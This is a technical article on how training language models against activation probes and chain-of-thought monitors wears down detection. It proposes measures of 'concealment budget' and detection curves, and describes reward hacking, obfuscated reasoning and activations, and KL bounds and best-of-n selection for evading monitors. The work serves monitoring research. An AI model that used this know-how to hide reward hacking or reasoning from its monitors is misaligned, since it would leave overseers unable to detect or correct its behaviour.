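# Training effort spent on hiding from probes and chain-of-thought monitors, and how fast detection falls

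## Monitors, and what it means to train a model against one

A monitor is a system that checks a language model for misbehaviour. Some monitors read the model's text, and others read the network's internal activations. A developer can use a monitor only to flag misbehaviour, or can also train against it by reducing the model's reward whenever the monitor flags something. The model may then stop misbehaving, or it may continue in a form that the monitor does not recognise, which leaves the developer with the original problem and a monitor that no longer detects it. The outcome depends partly on how much training the model undergoes with this penalty. That amount is the concealment budget, and the open question is how to measure it and how quickly detection falls as it grows.

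### A coding model that hardcodes its answers

A model trained on small programming problems might earn a reward of 1 whenever its program passes the problem's visible test, such as returning 12 when given the list 3, 4, 5. The intended program adds up the list, but a shorter one that returns 12 for any input earns the same reward, so training strengthens both solutions. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in this kind of environment, with one visible test per problem and two held-out tests that did not affect the reward. After 120 training steps with no monitor, 98% of the sampled programs passed the visible test but failed a held-out one.

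This is reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. It can take forms other than hardcoding. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built environments in which a coding model can overwrite the function that runs its tests, a medical chat model can agree with a patient's mistaken diagnosis, and a biography writer can pad its text with invented facts. Researchers must also decide whether to count failed attempts, such as when a model deletes one failing test but still fails another and so earns no reward. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) count them in *HACKTRACE*, and found that monitors trained only on successful exploits could rank failed attempts as less suspicious than honest work.

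Now suppose that the developer has a monitor which gives each response a suspicion score $m$ between 0 and 1, and subtracts it from the reward with some weight $\lambda$:

$$R_{\text{train}} = R - \lambda m$$

Jiang and colleagues use a penalty of this form. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a hardcoded program that the monitor scores at 0.9 still receives a reward of 0.55, more than an honest program that fails the test, even though the monitor has detected the hack. With $\lambda = 2$, the same program receives −0.8. But a hardcoded program that the monitor scores at only 0.1 receives 0.8, close to the full reward for an honest pass, because the penalty depends only on the monitor's score and not on whether the program cheats.

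### What each monitor reads

As a language model processes text it computes, at every layer and for every token (a word or piece of a word), a long list of numbers, the activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the simplest version, the linear probe, which comes to

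$$s = \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j + b\Big), \qquad \text{flag if } s > \tau$$

Here $x_j$ is the activation vector at token $j$ in one chosen layer, $n$ is the number of tokens, $w$ is a vector of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The threshold $\tau$ converts this score into a yes-or-no classification. Developers fit $w$ and $b$ on labeled examples. The probe adds very little computation, since the model computes the activations anyway.

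The vector $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far a response lies along it. In 2024 Anthropic researchers found such a direction using the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with no and once with yes. They subtracted one answer's activation vector from the other's and projected new prompts onto the difference. The projections almost perfectly separated prompts on which a model deliberately trained to misbehave would write insecure code from prompts on which it would behave normally. The researchers warned that planting the behaviour may have made this direction more prominent, and that deception which arose naturally might not show up as clearly.

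A sparse-autoencoder detector adds a stage of translation. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as a few active features, which often line up with concepts a person can recognise. In the detector of Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, the features at each token pass through standardisation and a compression step into a linear classifier, which gives a probability of reward hacking:

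$$p_{t,\ell} = \sigma(w_\ell^{\top} z_{t,\ell} + b_\ell)$$

where $z_{t,\ell}$ stands for the processed features at token $t$ and layer $\ell$. The detector averages these probabilities over tokens, then over layers, and flags the response if the average reaches 0.5. Its classifiers learned from two versions of a model, one fine-tuned on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking, and the label on each activation was the version it came from. Strictly, then, they learned to tell two models apart. Whether a particular response was a hack is a further question, which Wilhelm and colleagues checked against the judgments of another language model.

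A chain-of-thought monitor, usually another language model, reads the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but has no access to the model's activations. Zhou and Tao's monitor receives the problem, the visible test, the reasoning and the final code, and returns a suspicion score between 0 and 1. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as the ability of a monitor to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. It treats monitorability as depending on both the monitor and the agent, so a better monitor raises it, as does reasoning that is easier to follow. Wong and colleagues also use a language model as judge, but theirs reads only final outputs because they trained their model without a chain of thought. Results about output judges may not carry over to monitors that read reasoning.

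### How the score reaches the weights

In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses and the training program scores them. Each complete response, including any reasoning, is called a rollout. After scoring a batch of rollouts, the program updates the model's weights once to make the higher-scoring responses more likely. This update is called an optimizer step. Wong and colleagues trained for 400 steps in their coding environment, sampling 16 rollouts for each of 16 prompts, or 256 rollouts per step.

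They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), as did Zhou and Tao and Jiang and colleagues. GRPO compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. It takes the rollout's reward, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, the advantage, decides whether the step makes that response more or less likely. An invented group of four, with the penalty above at $\lambda = 2$, looks like this:

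| Rollout | Test reward | Monitor score | Reward after penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest program, fails | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.35 |
| Honest program, passes | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1.05 |
| Hardcoded answer, high score | 1 | 0.9 | −0.8 | −1.47 |
| Hardcoded answer, low score | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | +0.77 |

The step pushes the model towards the honest pass and, somewhat less, towards the hack that the monitor missed. GRPO can reinforce only responses that the model produced, so the push towards the hack depends on such a hack appearing in the sample. If the monitor had given all four rollouts the same score, the subtraction would have cancelled out and the monitor would not have affected the step, however large $\lambda$ was.

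Many runs also add a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from its starting distribution. A heavy KL penalty limits how far training can move the model in either direction.

### Where monitored training can end

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, assign +2 to a lie that the detector misses, +1 to a truthful answer and −1 to a lie that it catches. If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, lying earns $2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$ on average, which is less than the truth earns when $t$ exceeds one third. A fairly mediocre detector is therefore enough to make honesty the better policy, provided that $t$ doesn't fall during training. If training reduces $t$ to zero, lying earns 2, the highest possible payoff. Some runs produced honest models and others produced evasive ones, depending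 on the detector's accuracy, the amount of exploration and the strength of the KL penalty.

The behaviour may therefore stop, it may continue and be flagged, or it may continue unflagged. Jiang and colleagues saw something close to each in a single coding environment. A strong penalty from an activation monitor cut cheating from more than four fifths of passing solutions to a few per cent. At a weight of 0.5 the same kind of penalty left cheating about where it had been, which they put down to the balance of rewards. When the penalty came from a detector based on word frequencies, cheating returned in a form that this detector scored as harmless. (Some runs simply break down and produce degenerate text. Wong and colleagues count these as hacking too.)

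Behaviour that continues unflagged involves either obfuscated activations or obfuscated reasoning, depending on what the monitor reads. Activations are obfuscated when a monitor scores them as harmless although the behaviour it should detect is present. This can happen because the model writes a different kind of text, which the probe would have misjudged even before training, or because the model's internal representation has changed for text that the probe used to catch. Wong and colleagues distinguish the two by running the same response through both the starting model and the trained model and comparing the probe's scores. If a hack scores 0.8 on the starting model's activations and 0.3 on the trained model's, the change in representation accounts for the drop of 0.5. They consider this change more worrying than a change in the text, since other tools that read the model's internals may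 fail along with the probe and nothing in the text would reveal the failure.

Obfuscated reasoning is written reasoning that no longer reveals misbehaviour the model still carries out. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* describes open models trained with a joint reward for the task and for satisfying a monitor. The models came to write benign-looking reasoning while they continued hacking, but linear probes on their activations kept a high recall. "Undetected" is therefore always relative to a particular monitor, since another monitor may catch a model that the first one missed.

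### Why a falling score is ambiguous

Let $p$ be the share of responses that hack, $t$ the share of hacks that the monitor flags, and $f$ the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. The developer sees only the overall share of flagged responses:

$$\text{flagged} = p\,t + (1-p)\,f$$

Suppose that before monitored training, the model hacks in 80% of responses ($p$), and the monitor flags 90% of hacks ($t$) and 1% of other responses ($f$). The monitor then flags about 72% of all responses. After training, it flags 1%. Hacking may have vanished, leaving only false alarms, or the model may hack as often as before while the monitor catches only 1% of the hacks. Both cases give a flag rate of exactly 1%. The developer could solve for $p$ if $t$ were sure to stay at 90%, but training may have changed $t$.

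Zhou and Tao ran into this ambiguity. They penalised reasoning that settled on its final answer early, on the grounds that a hardcoded answer is available at once. All six runs trained this way finished with a median score of zero, but the share of hacking programs ranged from 9% to 94%, so a low score did not indicate a clean model in any of them. Their activation probe read a different token during training from the one they had validated it on, and its score was practically zero from the first recorded step, before training could have had much effect on it. The held-out tests, which neither the reward nor the monitor used, did distinguish the runs. Such an independent check is often harder to find outside programming.

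### Two measures of detection

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a monitor scores a random bad case above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Zhou and Tao's chain-of-thought monitor had an AUROC of 0.505 before anyone had trained a model against it, so it was already close to chance. The detection rate at 1% false positives is the share of bad cases that score above a threshold set to flag at most 1% of harmless cases.

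Two monitors with the same AUROC can catch very different numbers of bad cases at a low false positive rate. For example, 10 bad cases and 100 harmless ones make 1,000 pairs of one bad and one harmless case. Monitor A scores five harmless cases above every bad case and the other 95 below every bad case, so it orders 950 pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.95. Monitor B scores nine bad cases above every harmless case and the tenth above only 50 of them, which also gives 0.95. At 1% false positives, which here allows one false alarm, monitor B catches nine of the ten bad cases and monitor A catches none.

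The difference matters most when harmless cases are common, as they are in ordinary use. Among a million responses of which 1,000 are bad, a 1% false-positive rate produces 9,990 false alarms. Monitor B finds 900 of the bad responses at that rate. Monitor A finds none until the developer lowers the threshold far enough to accept almost 50,000 false alarms. AUROC doesn't show this difference because it averages over all thresholds, including many that produce too many false alarms to be usable. For the same reason, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when choosing thresholds for Gemini. Near the top of the scale, small gaps in AUROC can also correspond to large gaps in detection. Jiang and colleagues' best monitor that needed no extra pass through the model reached an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.990 to 0.993 for two rival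 probes. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 99% of shortcuts, while the rival probes caught 91 to 93%.

Published detection rates are comparable only at the same false-positive rate. Wong and colleagues set their thresholds to give a 5% false-positive rate, while Cundy and Gleave typically varied the rate between 0.01% and 10%. Estimating the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate also takes a lot of harmless data. With only 100 harmless responses, the threshold depends on one or two unusual ones.

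## How to measure the training effort spent on concealment

If a monitor catches 90% of hacks before training and 40% afterwards, how worrying the drop is depends on how much training it took. The concealment budget is the amount of training in which a monitor's verdict, or a proxy for it, pushes the model towards being undetected. Proxies count because the penalty need not come from the monitor that later checks the model. For example, Zhou and Tao penalised early commitment to an answer, which is only a proxy for hardcoding. Training that only improves the model at its task doesn't count towards the budget.

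Researchers could measure the training effort spent on concealment in optimizer steps, rollouts, tokens, floating-point operations (FLOP), KL divergence or rounds of monitor retraining. The same run can look short in one unit and long in another.

### Steps, rollouts and tokens

Optimizer steps are the easiest unit to take from a training log. Each step updates the model produced by the previous one, so the number of steps matters if evasion develops gradually. But the number of rollouts per step varies between training runs. Wong and colleagues used 256, while *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) gives about 8,000 as a typical total batch for a 32-billion-parameter model. At those sizes, a hundred steps would use 25,600 rollouts in the first case and about 800,000 in the second.

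The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, usually changes with the batch size. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared several rules for setting the learning rate in reinforcement learning on language models, and got the best results by raising it with the square root of the batch size. Under that rule, a batch 64 times larger gets a learning rate eight times higher. The word "step" is also ambiguous, because it can mean a round of sampling or a single update to the weights. *RL Hyperparameters*, part of the documentation for Thinking Machines' commercial training service Tinker, describes a setting that splits one batch of rollouts into several smaller ones and updates the weights after each. A hundred rounds of sampling can therefore contain several hundred optimizer steps.

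Research on ordinary training has put a formula to the trade-off between steps and samples. *Scaling Law for Language Models Training Considering Batch Size* (2024) gives it as

$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}}-1\right)\left(\frac{E}{E_{\min}}-1\right)=\gamma$$

where $S$ is the number of steps and $E$ the number of samples needed to reach a certain loss, $S_{\min}$ and $E_{\min}$ are the smallest possible values of each, and $\gamma$ depends on how the noise in the gradient varies over training. Take $\gamma = 1$, $S_{\min} = 100$ and $E_{\min} = 10{,}000$. With a batch of 100, the run needs 200 steps and 20,000 samples. With a batch of 1,000 it needs 110 steps and 110,000 samples. Measured in steps the second run took about half the effort, and measured in samples it took five and a half times as much.

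The ratio $E_{\min}/S_{\min}$ is called the critical batch size, and *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) estimated it for image classifiers, language models and game-playing agents. It can also change within a run. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), Merrill, Arora and colleagues increased the batch size as training progressed and reached a slightly better loss than the original run with 43% fewer gradient steps. Both papers measured loss or reward on ordinary tasks, and evading a monitor might follow a different curve, so a study that changes the batch size should measure the effect rather than assume the same conversion applies.

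Counting rollouts removes the dependence on batch size, at least on paper. Cheng and colleagues write the total as

$$C = B_p \cdot n \cdot M$$

with $B_p$ problems per batch, $n$ rollouts per problem and $M$ update steps. Rollouts are a natural unit for concealment because reinforcement learning can strengthen an evasive response only after the model has produced one, so $C$ is the number of opportunities to find it. The difficulty is that 120 steps of 128 rollouts and 15 steps of 1,024 rollouts give the same total of 15,360, and the second run has far fewer chances to build on what it finds. Cheng and colleagues concluded that parallel and sequential compute are not interchangeable. Small groups of rollouts improved quickly and then levelled off, larger groups kept improving for longer, and groups of up to 2,048 per problem did no better than groups of 512. A budget in rollouts should therefore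 come with all three factors and the learning rate.

Cheng and colleagues counted rollouts rather than tokens because no one can predict how long a model's responses will become. This isn't a problem after the run, when the tokens can be counted. Tokens are also the fairer unit when some rollouts are one-line answers and others are long sessions with tools. But if training halves the length of a model's reasoning, each step uses fewer tokens, and the budget seems to grow more slowly even though the monitor scores as many responses as before.

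### FLOP, KL divergence and rounds of retraining

Converting tokens to FLOP measures the computation a developer pays for. FLOP are a poor measure of pressure across model sizes, because a larger model uses more of them for the same number of updates under the same monitor. The total may also include the monitor's own compute. One of Zhou and Tao's scorers cut each reasoning trace at five points and sampled four continuations of up to 64 tokens at each, adding up to 1,280 tokens per rollout. A second scorer used a single cut and needed only 256. Both scorers gave the model one penalty per rollout.

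KL divergence measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point, whatever the batch size or learning rate. It is an established measure of optimization effort. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, plotted a model's true performance against its KL divergence from the starting model, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, still define effort as a KL budget. The measure is also fairly comparable across model sizes. Gao and colleagues found that true performance peaked at almost the same KL for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Bounds on how far detection can fall also use KL divergence.

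It is much less reliable across training methods. Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. For best-of-$n$ the divergence is

$$\text{KL}_{\text{bon}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

so choosing among 1,000 responses costs only about 5.9 nats. Reinforcement learning used far more KL for a comparable gain, and without a KL penalty its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Doubling the steps would then multiply the KL by about four. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare different optimization methods, for a reason that applies directly to concealment. A model can move a long way in directions that have nothing to do with the reward, and a very small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially. A run that teaches a model mathematics while lightly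 penalising it for suspicious reasoning will show a large KL, most of which has nothing to do with the monitor.

A KL penalty makes it harder to convert KL distance back to training steps. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a model under a heavier penalty may need more steps to cover the same distance. The KL in a training log may also be a different quantity. Tinker logs the divergence between the copy of the model that generated the data and the copy in training, and recommends keeping it below about 0.01. This divergence is used to check that the run is healthy, and does not measure distance from the starting model.

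The last unit is the round, which applies when the developer keeps updating the monitor. In each round, the developer refits the monitor on the current model and then trains the model against the new version. The number of rounds shows how often the model had to find a new way past the monitor. But a round can last 20 steps or 2,000, and the monitor can be refit on fifty examples or fifty thousand, so the number of rounds is much more useful alongside a count of rollouts than alone.

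### Converting one study's settings

In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models on flawed rewards, such as a reward for exceeding a stated word limit. They trained for 120 steps on this length task, 250 steps on a task in which the model judges two responses, and 800 steps on a coding task. They used a batch size of 16, a group size of 8, and a maximum rollout length of 8,192 tokens.

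Every total changes by a factor of eight depending on whether the batch size of 16 counts problems or rollouts. With eight rollouts per problem, each step has 128 rollouts if it counts problems, but only 16 rollouts, from two problems, if it counts rollouts. Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* counts rollouts, since it divides the effective batch size by the number of responses per prompt to get the number of unique prompts. Yan and Hewitt used Tinker, and the documentation from Thinking Machines defines the batch size as the number of unique problems, so each step probably had 128 rollouts.

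A common rule of thumb is that a forward pass takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter for each token. Sampling a token takes one forward pass, and training on it takes another forward pass and a backward pass. Yan and Hewitt used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and keeps the original weights fixed, so the backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward pass. The total is about six FLOP per active parameter for each token, compared with about eight when updating all the weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the active parameters for two of the models, 3.61 billion for gpt-oss-20b and 5.13 billion for gpt-oss-120b.

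| Task | Steps | Rollouts | Maximum tokens | Maximum FLOP, gpt-oss-20b | Maximum FLOP, gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 120 | 15,360 | 126 million | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ | 3.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Judging | 250 | 32,000 | 262 million | 5.7 × 10¹⁸ | 8.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| Coding | 800 | 102,400 | 839 million | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ |

The token and FLOP figures assume that every rollout reaches the token limit. This certainly overstates the length of the rollouts, because Yan and Hewitt gave a reward of −1 to any rollout that used up its tokens. The figures also leave out the prompts and the extra compute needed for attention over long texts. With 16 rollouts per step, the coding run would have had only 12,800 rollouts.

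Every run in this table has a concealment budget of zero because no monitor's score entered the reward. Yan and Hewitt used monitors only to evaluate the reasoning, and they still found low monitorability. Using total compute as the budget would wrongly attribute up to 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of concealment pressure to the coding run. If that run had included a monitor penalty in its last 100 steps, its budget would have been 12,800 rollouts, an eighth of the total.

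### Nominal and effective budget

Those 12,800 rollouts would be the nominal budget, the effort that the run's records show. The effective budget is the part in which the monitor's signal actually varied and could shape the model. GRPO works with differences within a group, so a simple count is

$$B_{\text{eff}} = \sum_{g} n_g \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[\text{the monitor's term varies within group } g\big]$$

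where $n_g$ is the number of rollouts in group $g$ and the indicator is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the monitor's score varied in a quarter of the groups, the effective budget in the example would be 3,200 rollouts.

Training software often has a similar filter, but it uses the total reward. Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 402* explains that a group whose rollouts all earn the same reward produces no gradient, and that users can choose to drop such groups. This filter would miss some of the monitor's influence. Suppose a group contains honest programs that fail and earn 0, and hardcoded programs that pass and earn 1 but lose 1 to the monitor's penalty. Every total is 0, so the group has no effect on the weights, but without the monitor it would have reinforced hardcoding. The count should therefore be based on the monitor's term in the reward, not the total.

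The two budgets can differ widely, as they did when Zhou and Tao's training program read an activation probe at the wrong token. The nominal budget was the full 120 steps in each of three runs, but the probe's score stayed around 10⁻⁹ throughout. Differences of that size have practically no effect beside a task reward of 1, and Zhou and Tao describe these runs as close to training with no monitor. A strict test for variation would still count such differences, so the condition in the formula needs a minimum size. Reporting that the models "kept hacking after 120 steps against a probe" would be misleading, because the probe had almost no influence on training.

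Logged penalties can also be misleading. For their early-commitment scores, Zhou and Tao standardised the score within each group before turning it into a penalty. This removes the score's scale, so a group whose scores differ slightly can produce penalties as large as a group whose scores differ widely. The average penalty stayed between 0.17 and 0.26 in every run, but this doesn't show how the raw score changed, so a log should include both.

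### What to record beside the amount

Two runs with the same effective budget can still differ a great deal in pressure. The weight of the monitor term is an obvious thing to report, but it has a meaning only relative to the other rewards. Zhou and Tao used a weight of 1.0 for all their monitors and note that this did not make the pressures equal, since one penalty was a raw score and the others were standardised. Wong and colleagues use a ratio which they call monitor reward dominance:

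$$\operatorname{avg}_{t_0 \to t_{20}}\left(\frac{|r_{\text{monitor}}|}{|r_{\text{format}}| + |r_{\text{correct}}|}\right)$$

Dominance is the size of the penalty divided by the size of the remaining reward, averaged over the first 20 steps, before hacking emerges. If the penalty averages 0.2 and the other rewards average 1.0, the dominance is about 0.2. It measures the pressure at the start and doesn't show how long the pressure lasted, so it doesn't replace a count of that duration.

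The form of the signal determines how much the model can learn from each rollout. With a yes-or-no verdict, hacks that score 0.55 and 0.99 receive the same penalty, so training doesn't favour the lower score. With a penalty proportional to the score, every small reduction in the score lowers the penalty. Wong and colleagues tested both, along with screening, which drops flagged rollouts from training so that the model is neither punished nor rewarded for them. A gradient carries the most information, because it gives the optimizer a direction in which to change the activations without first sampling a response that scores lower. Zhou and Tao's probe would have sent a gradient back through the network if it had worked.

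Detection can be measured with a frozen monitor, which stays as it was before the model was trained, or a refitted one, which the developer trains again on the changed model. A frozen probe may fail only because the model now represents the same information in a different direction. If a refitted probe recovers most of the lost detection, the information is still in the activations. If it does not, the model may have hidden the property more thoroughly, or the new probe may have had too little data. "Frozen" can also describe the model that the probe runs on. Wong and colleagues point out that many earlier studies ran their probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which was given the trained model's text. The trained model cannot evade that kind of probe by changing its own internal representation, because the probe reads only the copy's activations.

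Single runs are weak evidence here. In Zhou and Tao's experiment, three runs with the same probe turned into almost pure hacking at steps 28, 58 and 49. With one of their other penalties, one run did so at step 54 and two had not done so by step 120. They calculate that with three runs per monitor, even a split of three against none would give a p-value of 0.1. Wong and colleagues ran each experiment with ten seeds. Failed runs should be reported too, as Zhou and Tao do when they disclose that they discarded and repeated a run that had collapsed into useless output. Discarded runs also count toward the training effort. If a developer trains ten models and keeps the one that best evades the monitor, the effort includes the training of all ten.

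Finally, a control run without the monitor shows the effect of the task reward alone. Any fall in detection that also appears in this run cannot count as an effect of training effort spent on concealment. Zhou and Tao's unmonitored run reached the hacking regime at step 54, within the range of the three probe runs, which is consistent with the probe having no effect. Wong and colleagues also trained models in a version of the environment without the loophole, to measure how well the model could do honestly.

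### The curve of detection against effort

Let $D(b)$ be the detection rate at 1% false positives after an effective budget $b$, measured only on responses that an independent check has identified as misbehaviour. Plotting $D$ against $b$ gives the detection curve. Its half-point is the smallest budget at which detection has fallen to half its starting value:

$$b_{1/2} = \min\{\,b : D(b) \le \tfrac{1}{2}D(0)\,\}$$

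Suppose a monitor catches 92% of bad cases at the start, 80% after 5,000 rollouts, 50% after 10,000 and 42% after 15,000. Half of 92% is 46%, and a straight line between the last two points puts the half-point at 12,500 rollouts. AUROC has to be measured from chance, which is 0.5, so a monitor that starts at 0.95 reaches its half-point at 0.725, not 0.475.

Training can also shift the scores of harmless responses, so researchers need to reset the threshold at each checkpoint to keep false positives at 1%. Detection may also dip below half at one checkpoint and recover at the next. Zhou and Tao had the same problem with noise when deciding when hacking began, so they required five consecutive steps below a limit. They then tried nine versions of the rule. The estimated start moved by several steps, but the same runs crossed the limit each time. Researchers should test the half-point rule in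 a similar way, and report a run that never reaches the half-point as "more than 15,000 rollouts" rather than leave it out of the average. All of this requires saved checkpoints. Zhou and Tao did not keep their intermediate ones, so they can report how their monitors performed at the end of training but not how detection changed along the way.

The detection curve $D(b)$ needs a second curve beside it, $p(b)$, showing the share of responses that still misbehave. The share of all responses that misbehave without being caught is then $p(b)\,(1 - D(b))$. For example, if a model hacks 80% of the time and a monitor catches 90% of the hacks, 8% of responses are undetected hacks. If detection then halves to 45% while the model still hacks 80% of the time, undetected hacks rise to 44% of responses. If hacking instead drops to 10% as detection halves, undetected hacks fall to 5.5%, and by this measure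 the developer is better off than before, despite the weaker monitor.

A drop in hacking might also mean the model has lost the ability to solve anything. Zhou and Tao checked for this by looking only at programs that passed the visible test. In the three runs that had not turned to near-pure hacking, 70 to 79% of these programs also passed the held-out tests, compared with at most 3.4% in the runs that had.

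### A score for monitorability

Studies of chain-of-thought monitors often report a single score instead of a detection rate at a fixed number of false alarms. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, define it as

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, and TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. Imagine 200 responses, 80 of them hacks. The monitor flags 60 of the hacks and 6 of the 120 others. Its TPR is 0.75, its TNR is 0.95 and its score is 0.71. After training, the model produces 40 hacks, of which the monitor flags 12, and it flags 8 of the 160 other responses. The TNR is still 0.95 but the TPR is 0.30, and the score has fallen to 0.285. A monitor that flags half of all responses at random scores 0.25, while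 one that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

Guan and colleagues prefer this score to the more familiar F1, which combines the TPR with the share of flags that are correct, because F1 changes when the behaviour becomes rarer. With the first monitor above, F1 is 0.82. If only 20 of the 200 responses were hacks, with the same TPR and TNR, F1 would drop to 0.68, but g-mean² would stay at 0.71. This matters for a detection curve because training usually changes how often the model misbehaves.

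Sometimes the behaviour would have occurred anyway. A model that receives a hint in a multiple-choice question may choose the hinted answer by luck, and a monitor shouldn't have to find evidence of influence where there was none. For these cases Guan and colleagues compare how often the behaviour occurs with the intervention ($p_1$) and without it ($p_0$). From the two rates they calculate the smallest share of the behaviour seen with the intervention that the intervention must have caused:

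$$R_{\text{effect}} = 1 - \frac{p_0}{p_1}$$

They divide the monitor's TPR by this share, $R_{\text{effect}}$, cap the result at 1, and multiply it by the geometric mean of the two true negative rates. Yan and Hewitt apply the same formula to training, with the flawed reward as the intervention and a model trained on the correct reward as the control, which the formula requires. Suppose the model trained on the flawed reward hacks in 60% of its responses and the control in 15%, so $R_{\text{effect}}$ is 0.75. If the monitor flags 30% of the hacks, the adjusted TPR is 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40. With true negative rates of 0.81 and 1.00, the score is 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36.

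The score, g-mean², gives missed hacks and false alarms equal weight. A monitor with a TPR of 0.75 and a TNR of 0.95 gets the same 0.71 as one with a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.75, although the second raises five times as many false alarms. At the 1% false-positive rate used for the detection curve, TNR is fixed at 0.99, so g-mean² is almost identical to the detection rate.

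## What optimization theory predicts about detection

A chain-of-thought monitor reads only text, so if the monitor stays fixed, its flag rate can fall only when the model's text changes. A given drop in the flag rate therefore requires at least a certain KL divergence from the original model's text. Lowering an activation monitor's flag rate requires no minimum divergence, because a model's activations can change while its text stays the same.

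### The least a model must change

Suppose a frozen text monitor flags a share $p$ of responses before training and a share $q$ afterwards. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{new}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}) \;\ge\; q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

The bound follows from a standard inequality, which Aouad and colleagues use in a proof about reward models. For any function $f$ of the response,

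$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[f] \;\le\; \mathrm{KL} + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[e^{f}\big]$$

Let $f$ equal $t$ if the monitor flags the response and 0 if it doesn't. The left side is then $tq$, and the expectation on the right is $1-p+pe^{t}$, so the divergence is at least $tq - \ln(1-p+pe^{t})$ for every $t$. This expression is largest when $e^{t} = q(1-p)/(p(1-q))$, and substituting that value gives the bound.

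With $p = 0.95$ and $q = 0.05$, the minimum is about 2.65 nats. A model would reach this minimum if training divided the probability of every flagged response by 19 and multiplied the probability of every other response by 19. Any further change to the output would raise the value above the minimum. The minimum is for a whole response, so it averages less than 0.003 nats per token for responses of 1,000 tokens.

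A model can also make this move by becoming honest. To find the minimum for concealment, apply the bound to responses that are both bad and unflagged. If the starting model misbehaves in 10% of responses and the monitor flags 95% of those, unflagged misbehaviour has a probability of 0.005. Raising it to 0.5 needs at least

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.005} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.995} \approx 1.96 \text{ nats}$$

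For the same model, giving up misbehaviour altogether needs only $-\ln 0.9$, about 0.11 nats, because 90% of its responses are already honest.

The comparison can reverse if a developer adds the monitor after hacking has taken over, because the model may then be closer to evasion than to honesty. Zhou and Tao's unmonitored model ended up hacking in 98% of its programs. If a developer then added a monitor that caught 95% of hacks, unflagged hacks would start at 4.9% of responses and honest programs at no more than 2%. Raising unflagged hacks to half of all responses would need at least 0.84 nats, while raising honest programs to half would need at least 1.27.

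The minimum KL divergence is also very small for rare behaviour. Suppose a model keeps misbehaving in 10% of responses while the monitor's detection rate on those responses falls by half, from 95% to 47.5%. The model has to change only that tenth of its output, so the minimum is about 0.09 nats. If it misbehaves in 1% of responses, the minimum is 0.009 nats. A KL penalty averaged over all responses therefore does little to keep detection from falling for rare behaviour.

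### Choosing the best of n responses

Best-of-$n$ sampling can reach this minimum without changing any weights. It draws $n$ responses from the starting model and keeps one that the monitor does not flag, choosing at random if there are several. The monitor flags all $n$ with probability $p^n$, so with $p = 0.95$ the flag rate first drops below 5% at $n = 59$.

Gao and colleagues' formula, $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, gives a divergence of 3.09 nats for $n = 59$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that this widely used formula is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, so the divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats, however many samples are drawn, while the formula grows without limit.

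Selection by a yes-or-no monitor works the same way. At $n = 59$ the true divergence is 2.66 nats, the minimum needed to reach the resulting flag rate, and it cannot exceed $\ln 20$, or 3.00 nats, for any $n$. The formula is nearly exact when the score ranks many responses that are each very unlikely, so it suits a numerical suspicion score much better than a yes-or-no verdict.

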